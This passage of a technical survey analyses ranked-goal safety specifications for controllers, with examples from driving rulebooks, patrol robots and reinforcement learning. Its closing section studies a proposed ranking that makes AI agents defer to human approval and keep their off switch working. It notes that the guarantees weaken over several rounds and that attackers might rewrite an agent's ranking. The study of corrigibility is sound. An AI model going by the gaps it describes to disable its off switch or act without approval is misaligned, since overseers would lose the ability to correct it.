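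Yamauchi and Tei also bound the memory an optimal controller needs, and their bound depends on the probabilities as well as the number of states. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 1/100, and Min can instead offer Max a safe payoff of 0.999. To guarantee 0.999 whatever Min does, Max must be ready to make 688 attempts, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just below 0.001. Each attempt needs its own memory state, because reusing one would let the failures go on forever.

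This work includes an opponent but allows only one goal below the sure one. Berthon and colleagues rank several goals, but without an opponent. In 2023, Chatterjee and colleagues left the problem of ranking several recurring goals against an opponent for future work, and it appears to have no published solution yet.

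## Ranked goals as safety specifications for controllers

So far we have taken the ranking as given and discussed how to compute with it. A designer also has to decide whether a strict ranking is the right way to specify safety for a controller.

### The case for a strict order

A designer who gives a controller a single reward has to measure everything in the same unit. If a collision is penalized as much as 1,000 late arrivals, the controller will raise the collision probability by up to 0.001 to avoid one late arrival. If the designer later adds a reward for comfort, enough comfort can outweigh a collision too. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) consider choosing weights for the objectives too onerous in many applications, because many compromises look defensible and designers often have no clear way to prefer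 one.

A designer who ranks goals strictly doesn't have to give them numerical weights, only to say, for example, that avoiding collisions comes first, arriving second and comfort third. No gain in comfort or punctuality can then justify any added collision risk, and adding a goal at the bottom of the list leaves the earlier entries of the lex-value unchanged. Chatterjee and colleagues give the examples of a vehicle that should first avoid collisions and then perform well, and a robot that should first save as many lives as possible from a burning building and then save energy.

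A ranking can also be used to choose the best option when every option is bad. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer may want a controller to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be in its environment. A fixed safety requirement might then be impossible to meet.

But the designer still has to choose the order of the goals, and this choice can completely change the controller's behaviour. For example, a robot outside a burning building might have three plans.

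| Plan | Probability of no damage to the robot | Probability of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| stay outside | 1 | 0 |
| search slowly | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| search fast | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The robot stays outside if avoiding damage ranks first and searches fast if the rescue ranks first. Neither order leads to the slow search, even though that option achieves most of both goals.

### The order never trades

Suppose a car can take one of two routes. On the first, it crashes with probability 0.01 and otherwise arrives. On the second, it crashes with probability 0.0099 and otherwise gets stuck. The probabilities of avoiding a crash and of arriving are (0.99, 0.99) on the first route and (0.9901, 0) on the second. If avoiding a crash ranks first, the controller chooses the second route. Over 10,000 trips, this choice prevents an average of one crash and loses an average of 9,900 arrivals.

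A defender of strict priority can accept this result, since missing 9,900 trips to prevent one crash may be reasonable if the crash kills somebody. But the strict order gives a collision infinite weight relative to missed trips, so the car would make the same choice if the second route prevented only one crash in a billion trips. Nobody who drives to work accepts that weighting, because they risk a crash to get there. If the car can also stay parked without any risk, it will never leave, so the designer has to rule out parking explicitly.

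Wray and colleagues call the strict order "too rigid" because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in return for a large cost reduction. The choice between two routes can also depend on the fourth decimal place of an estimated crash risk.

### When a safety goal becomes empty

Strict priority can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the most important goal no influence. Suppose a robot has to patrol forever and can use either of two loops. At each step, it crashes with probability 10⁻⁶ on the inner loop and 10⁻² on the outer loop. If p is the risk per step, the robot survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

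| Number of steps | Survival on the inner loop | Survival on the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| forever | 0 | 0 |

The goal Safe(T) requires the robot never to crash. The probability of this is 0 on either loop, so the choice depends on the next goal. Suppose this goal is to visit a beacon, which is the first stop on the outer loop. Going there has value (0, 0.99) and staying on the inner loop has value (0, 0), so the robot goes to the beacon. After that, the loops are equal under both goals, so a lex-optimal strategy may stay on the outer loop, where the robot crashes after 100 steps on average, compared with a million on the inner loop.

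In a finite Markov chain, the token can avoid T forever with positive probability only if it can reach a region from which T is unreachable. Safe(T) measures the probability of reaching such a region without visiting T first. It does not measure how long the robot survives if it fails to reach one. If the robot in our example could park without risk, it would park at once and never patrol.

#### Ending the mission

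The usual remedy is to make the mission finite. A car's trip ends at its destination, so we can treat the destination as a sink. The probability of never crashing then becomes the probability of either completing the trip without a crash or stopping safely somewhere else. For a patrol, we can add a step counter to the states and end the mission after 1,000 steps. The probability of meeting the first goal is then 0.999 on the inner loop and 0.00004 on the outer one, so the inner loop is clearly better for that goal.

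The counter requires up to 1,001 copies of each state. We can avoid this by ending the mission with probability 0.001 after every step, so that a mission without crashes lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The robot then completes the mission safely with probability 0.999 on the inner loop and about 0.09 on the outer one. Many learning methods achieve the same effect with a discount factor, which gives later events less weight.

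A finite mission creates two new difficulties. First, a crash just after the end does not count, so the robot may finish in a position where it can no longer avoid one. The designer should therefore also require it to end in a safe place. Second, the strict order is again too rigid. If the robot visits the beacon once and then goes straight back to the inner loop, it gets about (0.989, 0.99). Never visiting the beacon gives (0.999, 0), which is lexicographically better because the safety goal, which previously had no influence, now overrules everything else.

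### Ways to allow a trade-off

A designer who wants something between these extremes has several options. The table applies four of them to the robot outside the burning building.

| Specification | What the robot does | No damage | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid damage with a slack of 0.1, then rescue | searches slowly with probability 2/3, fast 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| no damage with probability at least 0.95, then rescue | searches slowly | 0.95 | 0.70 |
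| maximize 5 × P(no damage) + P(rescue) | searches slowly | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| block every action that might cause damage | stays outside | 1 | 0 |

#### Slack

Wray and colleagues keep the ranking but give each goal a *slack* δ. The controller may fall short of the best value for a goal by up to δ if this helps with less important goals.

Their algorithm spends the slack one action at a time. It solves the most important goal, keeps every action whose value is within a small amount η of the best, and then solves the next goal with the remaining actions. If the controller loses η at every step and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of each later step, the total loss is

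η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total loss within δ.

The method was tested on road maps of ten US cities, with a car that can drive itself on larger roads. The ranking of goals depends on the state. Travel time comes first while the driver is attentive, and limiting fatigue comes first once the driver is tired. The expected travel time has a slack of ten seconds, to encourage the use of roads where the car can drive itself. On a map of part of Boston, the car takes a fairly direct route if the driver is attentive, and a longer route on which it can drive itself if the driver is tired.

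Two of the inventors later criticized this use of slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, note that it rules out too many actions and that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy within the total slack. The limit η keeps small losses at every step from adding up, but it also forbids a single larger loss. For example, with a total slack of 0.05 and γ = 0.999, each action may lose at most 0.00005. The controller then can't take a shortcut that loses 0.02 even once, although two such losses would fit within the total slack. Allowing a loss of 0.05 per action would be worse, since the controller could lose that much repeatedly, like the treasure hunter in the earlier example.

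Miura and colleagues instead apply the slack to the total from the starting state. They first find the best value for the most important goal, then optimize the second goal while keeping the first within δ₁ of its best value, and so on down the list. Without an opponent, each problem is a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the controller takes each action in each state.

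This method has costs of its own:

- The best strategy may have to randomize. In the burning building, a slack of 0.1 allows a rescue probability of 0.77 if the robot chooses its search speed at random, but only 0.70 if it has to pick one plan. Finding the best deterministic strategy is NP-hard.
- The proof that an optimal strategy exists and finishes the task assumes that never finishing has infinite cost for the first goal. This fails for a safety goal, because a parked car never crashes.

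#### Thresholds

With a *threshold*, a designer can set the requirement directly, such as a crash probability of at most 0.01, and then maximize the probability of arrival. In the example with two routes, the car then takes the route where it arrives with probability 0.99.

A threshold can become impossible to meet when conditions change. Suppose the fire spreads and the robot can now avoid damage with probability at most 0.90, even outside. The robot then cannot meet a required probability of 0.95, and the specification no longer determines what it should do. With a slack of 0.05, the requirement falls to 0.85 and the robot carries on. A designer who wants the robot to call for help when it cannot be safe enough may prefer the threshold. However, a threshold does not distinguish between risks that meet it. Crash risks of 0.01 and 0.0001 are both within the limit, so the robot may take the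 higher risk for a tiny gain in arrival probability.

Both slack and thresholds are fairly easy to handle if the controller faces only chance. If it also faces an opponent, both raise the problem of required minimum probabilities again, so the designer can lose determinacy and a guaranteed algorithm by allowing even a small slack.

#### Weights

With weights, the designer has to decide how much each goal matters relative to the others, but often only roughly. In the burning building, if the rescue has weight 1, the slow search is best for every weight between 4/3 and 14 on avoiding damage, so the designer does not need to know whether the right weight is 5 or 10. The range may be different for another building, though, and a weight that worked well in the first may lead the robot to an extreme strategy in the second.

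In any one finite game, a large enough weight reproduces a strict order, as we saw with the payoff W. But Wray and colleagues prove that some of their ranked strategies are not optimal for any weights, except possibly as one of several tied optima. Their example ranks two rewards differently in different states, so one pair of states requires a weight of 1/3 on the first reward and another pair requires 2/3. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences in a Markov decision process require a ranked pair of rewards rather than a single one. This is compatible with the result on W, because the weight there depends on the game.

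#### Shields

A *shield* is a program that sits between the controller and the machine and blocks unsafe actions. For Safe(T), it blocks every action that might make a visit to T unavoidable, the same actions we deleted earlier for a safety goal that must hold surely. The controller can use the remaining actions to pursue any goals, even if it is a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

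If a safety goal ranks first and has value 1, the pruning step for ranked goals has exactly the same effect.

Such a shield works against both an opponent and chance, but it requires a way to continue without any risk. On the patrol, every action carries some risk, so the shield would have to block them all. A softer shield blocks only actions whose immediate risk exceeds a limit. But if the limit is 0.001 per step, a robot that takes that much risk at every step survives 1,000 steps with probability only 0.37. The designer then needs to limit the total risk over the whole mission, as with slack.

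### Rulebooks for automated driving

Real self-driving cars have used ranked specifications, though simpler ones than those in stochastic games. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that the company nuTonomy used for its cars.

A *rule* assigns each possible course of events a number that measures how badly the events violate the rule. For a speed limit, this can be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, it can be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still slows down when it cannot avoid a collision.

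A *rulebook* ranks rules but may leave some pairs unranked. A course of events x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. If the rulebook ranks all the rules one above another, this is the lexicographic order. Leaving pairs unranked lets a regulator fix the important priorities and a manufacturer decide the rest. Designers may add new rules only at the bottom of the ranking, and they may use weights to combine rules of equal rank.

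Censi and colleagues showed the effect of the ranking in planning experiments with a Renault Zoe. In one, the car has to pass a stationary vehicle. If keeping a certain distance from obstacles ranks above staying in the lane, the planned path crosses the lane boundary. With the opposite ranking, the car stays in its lane and passes closer to the vehicle.

In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 12.9 metres to stop. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and the impact is slower. If collisions for which the car is at fault rank strictly above those that others cause, it stays in its lane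 and accepts a faster collision with the vehicle that is driving against the traffic. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should settle such priorities after a public debate.

The company's production code contained about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

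Rulebooks rank complete courses of events, including what other road users do, and leave predicting those events to the planner. They model neither chance nor an adversary, which helps them avoid the rigidity we saw earlier. All paths that the planner predicts to be free of collisions violate the collision rule by exactly 0, so they tie and lower rules can determine the choice. Likewise, the distance rule in the experiment is fully satisfied once the car is far enough from the obstacle. If the planner gave every path its own small collision probability, ties would be rare and the lower rules would hardly matter.

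Later work adds slack to rulebooks. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) cites a real-time driving controller from July 2026 that follows a rulebook with "priority-biased tiered slacks". In controllers of this type, a slack variable usually measures how far the controller breaks a rule, and the designer penalizes it. A large enough penalty proportional to the violation can prevent a car from breaking a rule to gain time, but a squared penalty cannot fully prevent this because it is close to zero for tiny violations.

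### Reinforcement learning with ranked rewards

Skalse and colleagues extend reinforcement learning, which does not need the model's probabilities, to ranked rewards. One of their methods estimates each action's long-run value for each reward separately. It keeps the actions whose value for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, narrows them down using the second, and so on. A second group of methods gradually adjusts a neural network to improve the first reward quickly and the later ones more slowly, while penalizing any loss on the earlier rewards.

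Skalse and colleagues prove that the first method converges to a lexicographically optimal strategy in finite models if the learner keeps trying every action and either the rewards are discounted or every run ends almost surely. The tolerance τ must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, which is unknown in advance. With a larger tolerance, the loss on the first reward can reach τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ for a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The learner may also act unsafely before it converges.

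They tested the methods in three simulated environments that contain chance but no adversary. In each, the learner had to minimize a safety cost first and maximize a reward second.

- **Cart.** The learner balances a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe region. All the ranked methods became fairly safe, and one of them earned about as much reward as methods that ignore safety.
- **Grid.** The learner crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it moves in a random direction with probability 0.1. The safest method earned no reward at all, much like the robot that stays outside the burning building. Two other ranked methods were about as safe as the better competing methods and earned more than any of them.
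- **Intersection.** The learner drives a car through dense traffic. No method caused noticeably fewer collisions than random driving, but the ranked methods still learned to reach the destination more often.

In the third environment, the car learns to arrive while crashing as often as a random driver, just as the patrolling robot heads for the beacon once it can no longer improve its chance of staying safe forever. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here, because they make progress on the second goal when the first is too difficult, but for a safety specification this is a serious failure. A threshold would at least show that the car doesn't meet the safety requirement.

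Other researchers have combined learning with thresholds or slack, in models that include chance but no adversary. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier threshold methods were heuristics without guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal state. Their alternative improves the most important goal that still falls short of its threshold, and changes the strategy only in directions that preserve the goals above it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use ranked rewards with slack to reduce harmful side effects that the designer's model omits. The agent learns from feedback which side effects to avoid, and the method reduced them in three test domains.

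#### Learning from recorded data

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids unsafe experiments by learning only from previously recorded data. It first minimizes the most important safety cost, such as collisions, then less important ones, such as traffic violations, and finally maximizes the reward. The learned strategy has to stay close to the behaviour in the data, because the data contains little information about other behaviour.

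Yang and colleagues describe safety as a "non-negotiable priority", but their definition gives each safety cost a budget. In the last phase, the learner may choose any strategy whose expected costs stay within these budgets. Even if it has already found a strategy with no collisions, it may switch to one with some collisions, within the budget, to increase the reward. This ranking with thresholds permits trade-offs that a strict order rules out.

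Yang and colleagues also estimate how much data their method needs. If T = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and ε is the permitted error in both the safety cost and the reward, their bound grows like T⁴/ε². Halving the error multiplies the bound by four, and planning ten times as far ahead multiplies it by 10,000. The guarantee assumes that the data covers every situation the learned strategy is likely to encounter. In simulated driving and robotics tasks, they report fewer safety violations and better performance than competing methods. Their model contains chance but no opponent. The budgets limit average costs, so individual runs can exceed them.

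### Ranking deference above an AI agent's task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a ranking for AI agents that people should be able to correct and shut down. The agent has five goals:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible side effects;
5. do its task well.

Nayebi enforces the ranking with weights. Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and every irreversible side effect carries a penalty of at least 0.1 before weighting. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy the conditions. The fourth weight has to be more than 20 times the fifth, so that no gain in task reward can outweigh the penalty for even the mildest irreversible action. As with the payoff W, this works only because there is a smallest possible violation.

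Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an optimal agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch intact and tells the truth. If the agent learns the five goals imperfectly, the probability of failure grows at most in proportion to the errors.

The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. It requires the margins between the weights to exceed anything the agent could gain later, which Nayebi bounds by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. The margin for side effects is smaller than the fourth weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9, and an agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead. Even for γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of a failure grows about tenfold with every further round.

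The model includes chance, hidden information and a human who may make mistakes, but no opponent within the game. Nayebi treats attackers separately, as people who might rewrite the agent and remove its ranking. No algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever misbehave, because one could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given program stops, and no algorithm can predict whether every program will stop. Nayebi shows that a randomized algorithm can check in polynomial time whether an agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.
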